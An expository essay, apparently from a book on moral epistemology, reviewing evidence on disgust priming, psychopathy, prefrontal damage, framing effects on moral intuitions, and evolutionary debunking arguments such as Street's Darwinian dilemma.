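Schnall, Haidt, Clore and Jordan described four more experiments in *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (2008). Their participants judged various acts while smelling a foul spray, while sitting at a filthy desk, after writing about a disgusting experience, or after watching a film scene of a drug addict searching a revolting public toilet. Disgust made some judgements harsher in each experiment, but in the last three it did so only for people who said they usually pay close attention to their bodily sensations.

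If such effects were large, they would be a serious problem for the motive view, because the feeling would have come before the judgement and changed it. But they would not support the source view. The word "often" has nothing to do with whether bribery is wrong, so anyone who judges more harshly because of it is making a mistake. At most, a defender of the source view could say that people use their feelings as evidence, and that experimenters can mislead them by planting a feeling with an irrelevant cause. Feelings may still be accurate in other cases, but experiments that only plant misleading ones cannot show that.

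### The effect shrinks

Landy and Goodwin collected 50 experiments, 19 of them unpublished, in which researchers made people feel disgust unrelated to the acts they were judging. They measured the effect on moral judgement by *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. Overall, *d* was 0.11, which is about a point and a half on a 100-point scale if the standard deviation is 14 points.

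Even this estimate may be too high. The average *d* was 0.17 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers or journals were more willing to publish positive results. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for this with a standard method, the estimate fell to –0.01. They also suspected that some experiments had caused moral disapproval along with disgust. For example, a person at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter for putting her there, and a person who has watched the film scene may disapprove of the addict.

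In an experiment similar to the hypnosis study, David and Olatunji trained people to feel disgust at the word "part" and then put it into stories about wrongdoing. But the word made no difference to how wrong people thought the acts were.

Landy and Goodwin did find larger effects for smells and tastes. The largest came from a 2011 experiment by Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz with only 57 participants. People who drank a bitter herbal tonic judged acts much more harshly than those who drank water (*d* = 1.09) or fruit punch (*d* = 1.22). The researchers thought political conservatives were especially susceptible.

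*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) reported 11 repetitions of this experiment, with 1,137 participants in total. The tonic did disgust people, who rated it 5.8 out of 7 for disgustingness on average. But their average rating of moral wrongness was 70.7 after the tonic, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after punch. One analysis found that the small difference between tonic and water was statistically significant. But if disgust were the explanation, the tonic should also have led to harsher judgements than the punch, and it did not. The study found no good evidence that conservatives reacted differently, although it included too few of them to settle the matter.

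Schnall and others have suggested that disgust affects judgement mainly when people do not notice a connection between the two. Ghelfi and colleagues could partly check this because they had asked most participants what they thought the study was about. Among those who had not guessed, the averages were 72.4 for the tonic, 67.9 for water and 72.2 for punch. The difference between tonic and water was larger in this group, as Schnall and others would expect, but the sweet, pleasant punch had about the same effect as the bitter, disgusting tonic.

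Disgust from an unrelated source therefore has little or no effect on moral judgement. This removes what Landy and Goodwin called arguably the best evidence that feeling causes moral judgement, but as they point out, it does not show that feeling plays no part. The anger provoked by a story about bribery could matter a great deal, but these experiments did not vary it. People may also have ignored their disgust because they knew it came from the drink, which would be sensible if they were using feelings as evidence.

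### Evidence from 2020 to 2026

Recent work has not revived the strong claim about disgust. *Age and moral disgust*, apparently from 2025, found that briefly showing people disgusting pictures did not make them judge more harshly, although the researchers did not check whether anyone had felt disgusted. Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, still describes the debate as unresolved, partly because it is unclear whether people who call a swindle disgusting mean they feel anything like nausea.

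An experiment in *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* (2025) comes closer to the question the earlier studies missed, because it made the act itself seem disgusting. Just under 200 people read descriptions of someone going to a crowded festival while ill, which varied in how harmful and how disgusting they made this seem. Harm explained about a third of the variation in people's moral ratings, while disgust explained almost none. The experiment covered only one kind of act, and a belief that an act is harmful can itself cause anger or sympathy. Still, the result counts against the idea that people condemn whatever revolts them. *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* also found that people attribute disgust to situations like a nurse changing soiled sheets without thinking that anyone has acted badly.

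*Scents of right and wrong* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent positive result. In three sessions two weeks apart, 36 Chinese students judged the same six acts with an open bottle of strawberry essence, fishy essence or water in front of them. They judged harmful acts, such as stepping on a kitten's tail, more harshly with the fishy smell than with the strawberry one. The smells made no difference to their judgements of impure acts, such as drinking urine. This is nearly the opposite of what theories linking disgust to purity predict. Because the reported difference is between a bad smell and a pleasant one, the strawberry smell may also have made students more lenient. Among 93 children aged three to six, only the four- to five-year-olds showed an effect. Effects found in small samples, and only for one category of act or one age group, often fail to reappear, so other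 researchers should repeat this study before anyone relies on it.

Other studies compare people who are easily disgusted with people who are not. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined studies of 72,443 people and found that the more easily disgusted make somewhat harsher moral judgements, with a correlation of 0.23. The link is reliable, but disgust need not be the cause of the judgements. According to *Reevaluating Moral Disgust*, sensitivity to many other feelings also goes with harsher moral judgement, and people who are easily disgusted also make stronger judgements about things unrelated to morality, so the correlation may arise because some people react strongly to everything.

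Researchers have also tested whether disgust from an unrelated source changes what people do. *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?* (2020) repeated three earlier experiments with 1,239 participants and found no effect on unethical behaviour. This result does not count against the motive view, because its defenders claim that guilt moves people to act on their moral beliefs, not that any unpleasant feeling does.

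### Psychopaths and the rules

If people find out what is wrong through feeling, those who lack it should be bad at telling right from wrong. If feeling only moves people to act, those who lack it should know right from wrong as well as anyone but care less. Psychopaths seem to offer a test. Psychologists usually identify psychopathy from an interview and a person's records, using a checklist that covers behaviour, such as a history of crime, and feelings, such as a lack of remorse.

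James Blair proposed that children learn that hitting is wrong because other people's distress upsets them. In his theory, a child who was not upset by it might learn that hitting is against the rules, but would think of this as a rule like any other. Most young children, by contrast, say that talking in class would be all right if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting someone would still be wrong.

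In *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995), Blair put questions of this sort to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. He expected the psychopaths to treat hitting like talking in class. Instead, they treated talking in class like hitting, saying it would be wrong even with the teacher's permission. Blair suggested that they wanted to show how well they had learned the rules, perhaps in the hope of release. The psychopaths were also less likely than the other offenders to mention the victim's suffering as a reason.

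That explanation is plausible, but it makes the result hard to use, because someone who calls everything wrong to impress a psychologist may still know which acts are worse.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl tried to remove this incentive in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012). They gave 109 prisoners a list of offences and told them that half were wrong even without a rule against them, while the other half were wrong only because of a rule. The prisoners had to sort the offences into these two groups, so they could not call them all morally wrong. Their total psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately they sorted, but some components of the score did, as did IQ.

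*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (2018), a meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, combined studies that used several kinds of moral test. Psychopathy correlated at about 0.16 with unusual decisions about moral dilemmas and at about 0.10 with poorer moral reasoning. These are real differences, but psychopathy accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in either measure. Differences this small seem unlikely to explain why psychopaths treat other people so much worse than most of us do.

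This favours the motive view over any theory on which people need moral feelings whenever they make a moral judgement. It also makes it more plausible that people like Coady's, who know what is wrong but feel no remorse, could exist, which is a difficulty for internalists. But someone who knows only what *other people* think is wrong can do the sorting task. A colour-blind man can learn from his friends that ripe tomatoes are red, and he might pass a written test on the colours of vegetables. That wouldn't show that his friends learned the colours without seeing them. Psychopaths could likewise have picked up moral knowledge from people who got it partly by feeling.

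Psychopaths also have some feelings, and the checklist measures these only roughly. A prisoner can get a high total score mainly for his behaviour, so the total is a poor guide to how people without moral feeling make moral judgements. The finding that some components predicted performance therefore deserves more attention than the main result.

### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

Adults with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the lower forehead, usually keep their intelligence and memory. But they often show little guilt or sympathy and make disastrous decisions about work, money and relationships.

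In *Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues compared six such patients with healthy people and with patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain. The six gave ordinary answers to most moral questions, including easy ones about seriously harming someone for selfish reasons. They differed on dilemmas like Footbridge, in which a person has to do something horrible to prevent a greater number of deaths. In another, villagers are hiding from soldiers who will kill them all if a crying baby gives them away. The six were more willing than the others to say smothering the baby was acceptable.

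The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that feeling *never* contributes to a moral verdict. If these patients judged differently because they felt less horror, then horror normally helps to produce the usual verdict. That explanation may be too simple, because there were only six patients and the damaged area does more than produce feelings. The patients also agreed with everyone else about most cases, so adults evidently do not need this part of the brain to make ordinary moral judgements.

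The study also cannot show whether the missing feeling carries moral information. A utilitarian could say that the patients saw the right answer because no irrelevant horror distracted them, and Joshua Greene had already used brain imaging to support a similar argument. Others would say that the patients could no longer see what is so terrible about smothering a baby. Koenigs and colleagues measured how the patients' answers differed from other people's, and there was no agreed list of correct answers.

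In *Are Ethical Judgments Intrinsically Motivational?* (2003), Adina Roskies used earlier studies of similar patients to argue against internalism. The patients could say what someone morally ought to do and explain why. But emotionally charged pictures did not make their skin sweat slightly, as they do in other people, and the patients' lives suggested that their moral judgements no longer guided them. Roskies concluded that they made sincere moral judgements without being motivated by them, so moral judgement does not necessarily motivate.

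An internalist may reply that the patients only repeat what they learned before their injuries. This seems unfair to the patients, who understand moral words and can apply them to new cases. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine objected, more convincingly, that the patients mostly judged what other people should do in stories, and that their main trouble was bad decisions of all kinds, not indifference to duty. Refuting internalism would require a patient who judged that he himself ought to do something right then, but felt no inclination to do it. Roskies's evidence makes such a patient easier to imagine but does not quite supply one.

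Damage to the prefrontal cortex seems to have different effects when it happens in early childhood. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered such damage before they were 16 months old. Both lied, stole and showed no remorse, as some patients injured later do. Unlike most of those patients, they also did badly on tests of moral reasoning. This suggests that people need feeling to acquire moral knowledge, but can keep much of that knowledge if they later lose the feeling. Two cases are thin evidence, and early brain damage can also disrupt learning in other ways. But the explanation fits the other findings well. If it is right, the view that feeling only moves us to act describes some adults better than it describes how anyone learns right from wrong.

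### Railton on trained feeling

In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), Peter Railton argues that the brain's affective system, which produces feelings, is a sophisticated learning system, whereas Haidt's critics and defenders often treat feelings as crude reflexes that reason has to correct. The system uses experience to estimate the value and risk of the available options, and revises these estimates when things turn out better or worse than expected. People notice the result as ease or unease, often without knowing what it is based on.

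In a 1990s gambling experiment that illustrates the idea, Antoine Bechara and colleagues had people choose cards from four decks, two of which paid larger prizes but lost money in the long run. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for the bad decks, and to avoid them, apparently before they could say what was wrong with those decks. Patients with ventromedial damage did neither. Later researchers asked players more detailed questions and found that most knew more about the decks than Bechara had thought. The players' feelings may therefore not have come before their conscious knowledge, but they did respond to the evidence, unlike crude reflexes.

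Railton thinks many moral intuitions come from the same kind of learning. He suggests that people who disapprove of Julie and Mark may be responding to the risk of siblings sleeping together. The story says that no harm came of it, but people would also disapprove of siblings who played Russian roulette and came away unhurt. A person who cannot explain her disapproval may still have a good reason for it, learned from years of experience with families.

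The clerk's pang could work this way too. Suppose she has spent five years watching the faces of customers who come back with broken-down cars. As she reaches for the contract, she may notice this customer's trusting manner and his old car outside, and feel uneasy before she has thought about what a new gearbox would do to him. The feeling would draw on more evidence than she could list. This gives the source view a believable explanation, which it has lacked since Hutcheson, of how a feeling could carry information that a person has not reached by reasoning. It also fits with the failure of the disgust experiments, because a well-trained system should not be much affected by a bitter drink.

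But only a person's own experience can train their feelings. If the clerk never saw the customers again, she would have had no chance to learn what happened to them. If her manager praised her for every sale and shouted at her for every lost one, she might come to feel uneasy about honesty. Huck lived on a raft with Jim and noticed how Jim missed his children, while a slave owner who sold a child could easily avoid seeing the mother afterwards. Railton's account explains both why Huck's sympathy was better informed than the owner's calm and how a whole society could train its feelings badly.

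It is also unclear what the trained feeling gives information about. The gamblers' unease warned them of losing money, which they already wanted to avoid. The clerk's unease may warn her that the customer will suffer, but she could have learned that by other means, and someone without a conscience could also predict it. Her unease warns her of a *wrong* only if her affective system already responds to his suffering as bad. Railton can say that it does because she has come to care about other people by feeling something of what they feel, and that this is how people learn that suffering matters. Hutcheson would have agreed, but Burnet would have asked how she knows she is right to care.

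## 1996 to 2026: how stable are moral intuitions?

Nobody has found the independent test of moral judgement that Burnet wanted. Even without one, the unexplained changes of judgement that troubled Sidgwick reveal some mistakes. Since the 1990s psychologists have measured how often moral judgements change in this way, mostly by looking for *framing effects*, which are changes in judgement about the same case caused by its wording or by the cases presented before it.

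### Wording and order

In the switch case, everyone learns that diverting the trolley will leave five people alive and one dead. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, found that people were more likely to agree with diverting it when the description mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the one. They also found that the order of the cases affected people's answers when a series contained a single kind of dilemma, but made no major difference in two other series. They stressed that the effects were not always large and did not always appear.

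A similar experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) had already become famous. As McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, while the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Of the people who read this version, 72 per cent favoured the certain programme. Only 22 per cent favoured it among those told instead that 400 people would certainly die under it, which is the same outcome.

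Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron used a story much like the clerk's. Nick is selling a 1984 Mazda and knows that a third of the cars from that year break down at 50,000 miles. When the buyer asks which year had the defect, Nick says 1983. Participants judged this lie three times, with the buyer as a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, reports that 88 per cent of those who began with the stranger thought it worse to lie to the friend, compared with 66 per cent of those who began with the friend.

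### Professional philosophers

Philosophers could reply that these participants were untrained, and that evidence about them does not show that trained philosophers have the same weakness. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this reply the expertise defence. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested it in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* by comparing philosophers with two other groups on several kinds of case, including trolley cases. The order of the cases affected all the groups about equally.

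The order of the cases also affected which general principles philosophers accepted afterwards, though Sidgwick had hoped that such principles would be more stable than judgments about single acts. According to the *doctrine of double effect*, killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. This would explain why pushing the man off the footbridge seems worse than diverting the trolley. Of the philosophers who had read the side-effect cases first, 62 per cent accepted the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who had read the other cases first.

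In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers a better chance to resist the effect of the order in which cases are presented, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated the switch case and one other, in which the agent either pushes a man in front of the runaway vehicle or drops him there through a trapdoor. The scale ran from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Diverting the vehicle averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The share of people who gave pushing and diverting the same rating rose from 24 per cent when diverting came first to 45 per cent when it came second.

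Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. Philosophers were no less affected by order than other people, even if they said they were experts on these problems or already had a settled opinion. They were also no less affected by wording in disaster problems like Tversky and Kahneman's. Of the philosophers, 79 per cent chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths, but 32 per cent did when they mentioned lives saved. The figures for other participants were 83 and 43 per cent.

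The order of the cases no longer made a clear difference to whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect (59 per cent in one order, 62 per cent in the other). The evidence that order changes verdicts on cases is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changes which principles people accept, which gives some support to Sidgwick's greater trust in principles.

Some of these changes might be reasonable. David Mandel suggested that people read "200 will be saved" as "*at least* 200 will be saved", which would make the certain programme more attractive than when it is described in terms of deaths. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the wording should then have had the same effect whether the problem came first or second, and it did not. Order might also matter for a good reason. Someone who has just imagined pushing a man to his death may notice a similarity to diverting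 a trolley that she would otherwise have missed, and this would be a good reason to rate the two alike. But people who read the cases in the opposite order could notice the same similarity when they reached the second case, and fewer of them rated the two alike.

### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, an American philosopher, used framing effects to attack intuitionism. Demaree-Cotton sets out his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

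1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where those intuitions are unreliable, and ought to know this, the intuitions are not justified unless an inference from other beliefs confirms them.
2. Moral intuitions that are subject to framing effects are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know that they are.
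5. Therefore, in those circumstances, moral intuitions are not justified without confirmation by inference.

The conclusion is compatible with people having justified moral beliefs, but it contradicts Prichard's claim that they need no proof of their duties. If the conclusion applies to the clerk's verdict, she may trust that verdict only if she can also support it by inference, for example from the principle that it is wrong to deceive people for gain.

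That principle also needs support. If she accepts it because it seems obvious, Sinnott-Armstrong can ask whether it would have seemed less obvious in a different wording. If she infers it from her verdicts on other cases, he can ask the same about those verdicts. The argument therefore leads towards something like reflective equilibrium, which faces Brandt's objection that coherent convictions may still be fictions.

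The second premise also depends on a moral judgement because, as *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* points out, the claim that a factor is morally irrelevant belongs to moral theory. This hardly matters for order effects, since nobody seriously thinks that the order in which someone reads two stories affects whether lying is wrong. It matters more when experimenters vary who is acting. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral Intuitions*, used a well-known story in which a traveller can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Among people who were not philosophers, 53 per cent said that a man called Jim would be obliged to shoot, but only 19 per cent said that they themselves would be. Philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 9 per cent saying that Jim would be obliged to shoot and 36 per cent saying that they would be.

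Demaree-Cotton doubts that this is a framing effect, because people know things about their own motives and abilities that they do not know about Jim's. That is a fair point, but it does not explain why the difference between people's judgments about themselves and about Jim went in opposite directions for philosophers and other people. The result also supports the earlier warning about applying studies of intuition to conscience, because what people think a stranger ought to do can be a poor guide to what they think they ought to do themselves.

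### How many judgements change

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise for the sake of argument but objects to the next two. Like Coady, she thinks a fallible source can still be worth trusting. Its trustworthiness depends on how likely it is that the wording or order determined someone's verdict, and Sinnott-Armstrong had not estimated this.

Her estimate uses the difference between groups. If 90 per cent of people call an act right in one version and 20 per cent in another, she infers that 70 in every 100 would have answered differently if they had read the other version. For the Mazda story the figure is 22. She applied this method to 30 statistically significant effects in published studies and found that, on average, about 80 per cent of people would have given the same answer either way. Sinnott-Armstrong had said that a belief is not justified if it has a 45 per cent chance of being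 false. She thinks a 20 per cent chance that the framing determined a belief is much less worrying, and that he has to explain why 20 per cent is too high.

She also suspects that dilemmas exaggerate the problem, because people have weak opinions about strange cases with no obvious answer. Even among trolley cases, people's judgments about some are more stable than about others. In one experiment, 48 per cent of people found it acceptable to push the man off the footbridge when they read that case first, and 46 per cent when they read it second. It is hard to imagine any order of stories that would lead someone to approve of torturing a child.

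McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, object that a difference between groups does not show how many individuals would change their answers. They are right, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that 70 per cent of people call an act wrong under one wording and 50 per cent do under another. This difference would appear if 20 in every 100 people changed from "wrong" to "not wrong", but also if 50 did and 30 changed the other way. Demaree-Cotton's 80 per cent is therefore the *largest* share of people who could have been consistent. The true share may be close to it, since a wording that makes an act sound better to one person probably does not make it sound worse to many others.

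McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described the same options either positively or negatively. In experiments that gave each version to a different group, the average effect was *d* = 0.50. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.22. If opinion is evenly divided overall, an effect of 0.50 means that about 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other give a particular answer, while an effect of 0.22 means about 55 and 45 per cent. The researchers say that moral intuitions are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests, but their uncorrected estimate implies a difference of about 20 points, similar to hers, and their corrected estimate implies about half that.

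The two analyses also measured different things. About 85 per cent of the effects in the later analysis came from Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem or variations on it. Demaree-Cotton had left that problem out because it asks people which programme they favour, not which is morally right. On either estimate, wording affects moral judgement more than unrelated disgust does.

### What a difference between wordings shows about accuracy

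If the correct answer is the same in two wordings of a question, a difference between people's responses to them limits how accurate people can be on average. In the example where 70 per cent call an act wrong in one wording and 50 per cent in the other, the share who answer correctly differs by 20 points, whichever answer is correct. The higher share can be at most 100 per cent, so the lower can be at most 80 per cent and the average at most 90 per cent. In general, if the gap is *g*, written as a fraction, average accuracy can be at most 1 − *g*/2.

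For a single act, the actual percentages are more informative than the gap between them. If the act is wrong, 70 per cent of people are right under one wording and 50 per cent under the other, an average of 60. If it is not wrong, the figures are 30 and 50, an average of 40. The average could reach 90 per cent only if everyone answered correctly under one wording. In this example, ordinary disagreement is a bigger problem for accuracy than the effect of wording. The 90 per cent limit is more useful for one person's verdicts on many acts, such as the clerk's verdicts on 100 sales.

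A small gap between people's answers to differently worded questions does not show that the answers are accurate. Roman fathers might have approved of abandoning infants however the question was worded. Andow (2016) makes this point in *Reliable but not home free?* against Demaree-Cotton, who describes intuitions as about 80 per cent reliable when her figures show only that they are about 80 per cent consistent.

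### Changes in strength

Andow is willing to grant that framing seldom reverses an intuition, but he argues that it is still a problem because it makes intuitions stronger or weaker. In his example, John and Jane both think it wrong to claim state benefits without being entitled to them, and both think that the state should support people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly about the first and Jane about the second, so they will probably design different benefit systems even though they agree on both points.

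Momentary effects can also have lasting consequences. Andow imagines a student whose class on climate change always follows a class on the ethics of reproduction. If the earlier class weakens her intuitions about what people owe to future generations, she may dismiss arguments she would otherwise have pursued, and later research a different subject.

There is less evidence that framing changes the strength of moral intuitions than that it changes people's answers. Andow found three suitable studies. The largest effects came from one by Alex Wiegmann and colleagues, in which changing the order of the cases moved the average rating of the switch case by 1.4 points on a six-point scale. But that study had only 25 people in each group, and the shift took the average across the midpoint, so it cannot have been a change in strength alone.

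Andow suggests that philosophers could avoid the problem by considering only which answer an intuition supports, not how strong it is. Anyone who agrees with Ross would find this difficult. When the clerk has to choose between warning the customer and driving her brother to his interview, she has little to guide her except how strong each duty seems to her.

This evidence is less of a problem for Ross's own claims to certainty, because they cover only what counts for or against an act. Andow notes that the philosopher Philip Stratton-Lake doubts that anyone who would push the man off the footbridge would deny that killing him counts against doing so. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses an experiment in which framing did not affect people's intuitions about which features of a case matter morally. Not everyone in that experiment agreed with the statements that intuitionists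 consider self-evident, but Dabbagh found much higher agreement in a follow-up study. If these results hold up, framing mainly affects how people weigh reasons, which Ross expected them to be unsure about.

### The same question a week later

Most framing experiments give each framing to different people, so they cannot show who would have changed their mind. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested the same people under different framings, for four types of framing effect. They concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgements are unreliable.

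In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people, nearly all British, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save others in six dilemmas. About a week later they asked the same questions in the same order and with the same framing, changing only the characters' names so that people would be less likely to recognise the stories. On average, 49 per cent of people changed their rating of a dilemma, and 14 per cent switched between "should" and "should not". These are percentages of individuals who changed, so changes in opposite directions do not cancel out. By the same arithmetic as before, average accuracy across the two sessions was at most 93 per cent.

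Answers to some dilemmas were much less stable than answers to others. Twenty per cent of people changed sides on whether to divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one, but only 8 per cent did on whether a surgeon should kill a patient and use his organs to save five others. Almost half of the participants did not change sides on any of the six dilemmas.

It is reasonable to change one's mind after thinking of a better reason. To find out how often this happened, the researchers asked the questions a third time and got usable answers from 241 people. Those who had changed sides once were more likely to do so again, which would be surprising if an argument had persuaded them. Only about 19 per cent of the changes of side between the first two rounds came from people who said that reflection or discussion had changed their mind. This figure is rough because people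 remember their own reasons poorly, but it would have to be very wrong for reasons to explain most of the changes.

People who changed sides moved by an average of 3.6 points on a seven-point scale, so most were not choosing almost at random between options they found evenly balanced. Carelessness is harder to rule out, because participants earned a dollar a round for judging imaginary cases with nothing at stake. The researchers excluded those who failed an attention check, but someone can read the instructions carefully and still give little thought to a dilemma about a shark attack. The clerk would probably think harder about a real customer, although her commission might also influence her judgment.

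Moral judgments can also depend on how researchers ask for them. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues report six studies with 719 participants in which people's ranking of two acts could reverse when researchers asked for it in a different but equivalent way. Consumers do something similar when they choose one product over another but offer to pay more for the one they rejected.

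### Checking one's own verdict

Framing effects are a reason for the clerk to check a verdict before she relies on it. She can do this in three ways:

- **Reordering.** If she has just heard a colleague lie about a car's mileage, her own silence may seem harmless by comparison. She can think instead of a dealer who volunteers every fault, and see whether her silence still seems harmless.
- **Rewording.** "I didn't bring up the gearbox" and "I let him buy a car that I knew would break down" may describe the same sale. The new description has to keep the facts and the question the same. *Wording effects in moral judgments* reports that people call acts "wrong" more readily than "forbidden" or "blameworthy", but those words differ in meaning, so someone who applies only one of them to an act need not be inconsistent.
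- **Waiting.** She can write down her verdict, put it away, and judge the case afresh a week later. If she remembers what she wrote, she may simply repeat it. A wait of 15 seconds, even with instructions to reflect, made no difference in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment.

She cannot read the second description as if she had never read the first. It can help to give one friend only the first version and another friend only the second, although the two may also disagree for reasons unrelated to the wording. Philosophers who were familiar with framing effects were still subject to them, so she should run the checks rather than assume that her training or confidence protects her.

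If her verdict changes, she learns that at least one of her answers was wrong, but not which one. She should then look for a reason that would settle the matter, and be slower to do anything she cannot undo. For example, if the customer can come back tomorrow, she can put off the sale.

If her verdict survives all three checks, she should trust it more only to the extent that mistaken verdicts are less likely to survive than correct ones. Suppose that 80 of 100 verdicts are correct, and that 95 per cent of the correct ones but only 70 per cent of the mistaken ones survive. That leaves 76 correct verdicts and 14 mistaken ones, so the share that are correct rises from 80 per cent to about 84. If mistaken verdicts survive as often as correct ones, the share stays at 80. Huck's mistaken belief that he ought to give Jim up would probably have survived all three checks.

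## 2005 to 2026: do the origins of intuitions discredit them?

### Darwin's hive-bees

A moral intuition that stays the same when the question is reworded or asked again a week later may still have a cause that has nothing to do with right and wrong. Charles Darwin raised this possibility in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He wrote that if people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Darwin thought such creatures would still have a conscience of some kind.

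According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, the religious writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked Darwin for making the brutality of bees moral. But he was describing what the women in his example would believe, not what would be right. They would feel as bound by conscience as we do. If our own moral feelings also come from whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, it is hard to see why we should trust ours more than theirs.

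A *debunking argument* concludes that a belief is unjustified because what caused it had no connection with its truth. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form:

1. Some process explains why a person believes something.
2. That process does not track the truth.
3. Therefore the person's belief is unjustified.

An argument about a belief's origin can show that someone has no right to hold it, but not that it is false. Someone who decides what to believe by tossing a coin, for example, may happen to be right. Often a belief's origin matters little, because people can examine the reasons for it. Kahane mentions a theory that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if they did, his critics would still have to answer the reasons he gave for them. But a person who relies on an intuition may have no further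 reasons to offer, so its origin matters more.

### What a debunking argument has to show

A man is wondering whether to read his late father's love letters. He puts the probability that this would be wrong at 0.3, based on what he already believes about privacy and the dead. Then he unties the bundle, and reading the letters strikes him as wrong. How much this intuition should change his estimate depends on how often such intuitions occur when an act is wrong and how often they occur when it is permissible.

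Suppose that they appear in 80 per cent of wrong cases and 20 per cent of permissible ones. Bayes's rule, the theorem that relates evidence to probability, gives the new chance that reading the letters is wrong:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

If the intuition appears in 80 per cent of both kinds of case, the calculation becomes 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.56) = 0.3, which is the probability the man started with.

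A debunking argument therefore succeeds completely if it shows that the intuition is no more likely to appear when an act is wrong than when it is permissible. Pointing to a cause in evolution or upbringing is not enough, because the ability to feel a sprained ankle also evolved and we can still trust it. Showing that the intuition often appears when nothing is wrong is not enough either. If it appears in 80 per cent of wrong cases and 60 per cent of permissible ones, its appearance still raises the chance that the act is wrong, though only to about 0.36. Sidgwick required critics to show that the cause produces mostly false beliefs, but they only need to show that it produces the intuition equally often in both kinds of case.

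Even if the argument succeeded completely, it would return the man to 0.3, not to zero, so it would not show that he may read the letters. He got the 0.3 from his other moral beliefs, so if the same argument discredits those, he has no figure to return to.

Nobody can measure the two rates directly without an agreed list of wrong acts, so debunkers have to infer something about them from how the intuitions arose.

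### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) directs such an argument at *realism*, the view that some truths about what is good or right do not depend on what anyone values or would value after reflection. For example, a realist thinks that Hitler was depraved no matter what he or anyone else might think.

Street starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. In very different cultures, people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that they should return kindnesses, and that deliberate harm deserves punishment. Creatures who believed the opposite would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem drawn to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them. She thinks people inherit unreflective tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, rather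 than moral judgements themselves, and that these tendencies influence the judgements they later make. If we had evolved more like lions, females might feel little resentment towards a male who had killed their young, and our considered morality would probably be different too. She admits that the details are speculative.

A realist then has to say whether these evolutionary pressures had any relation to the moral truth. If they had none, Street says, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, because we could reach the moral truth only by luck.

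The realist may reply that people have since corrected their values by thinking about them. Street answers that thinking about values means judging some of them by others. If evolution distorted all of them, the values people use to correct the others are distorted too. Brandt raised the same objection to reflective equilibrium, but Street adds a definite account of where the mistaken intuitions came from.

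If instead there is a relation, the obvious proposal is that grasping moral truths helped our ancestors to survive. Derek Parfit suggested that natural selection might have favoured an ability to respond to reasons, just as it favoured long necks in giraffes. Street calls this the *tracking account* and compares it with a rival, the *adaptive link account*, on which parents who judged that they should care for their children left more descendants simply because the judgement led them to do so. The judgement linked a situation to a useful response, much as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot stove, and would have worked equally well if it had been false.

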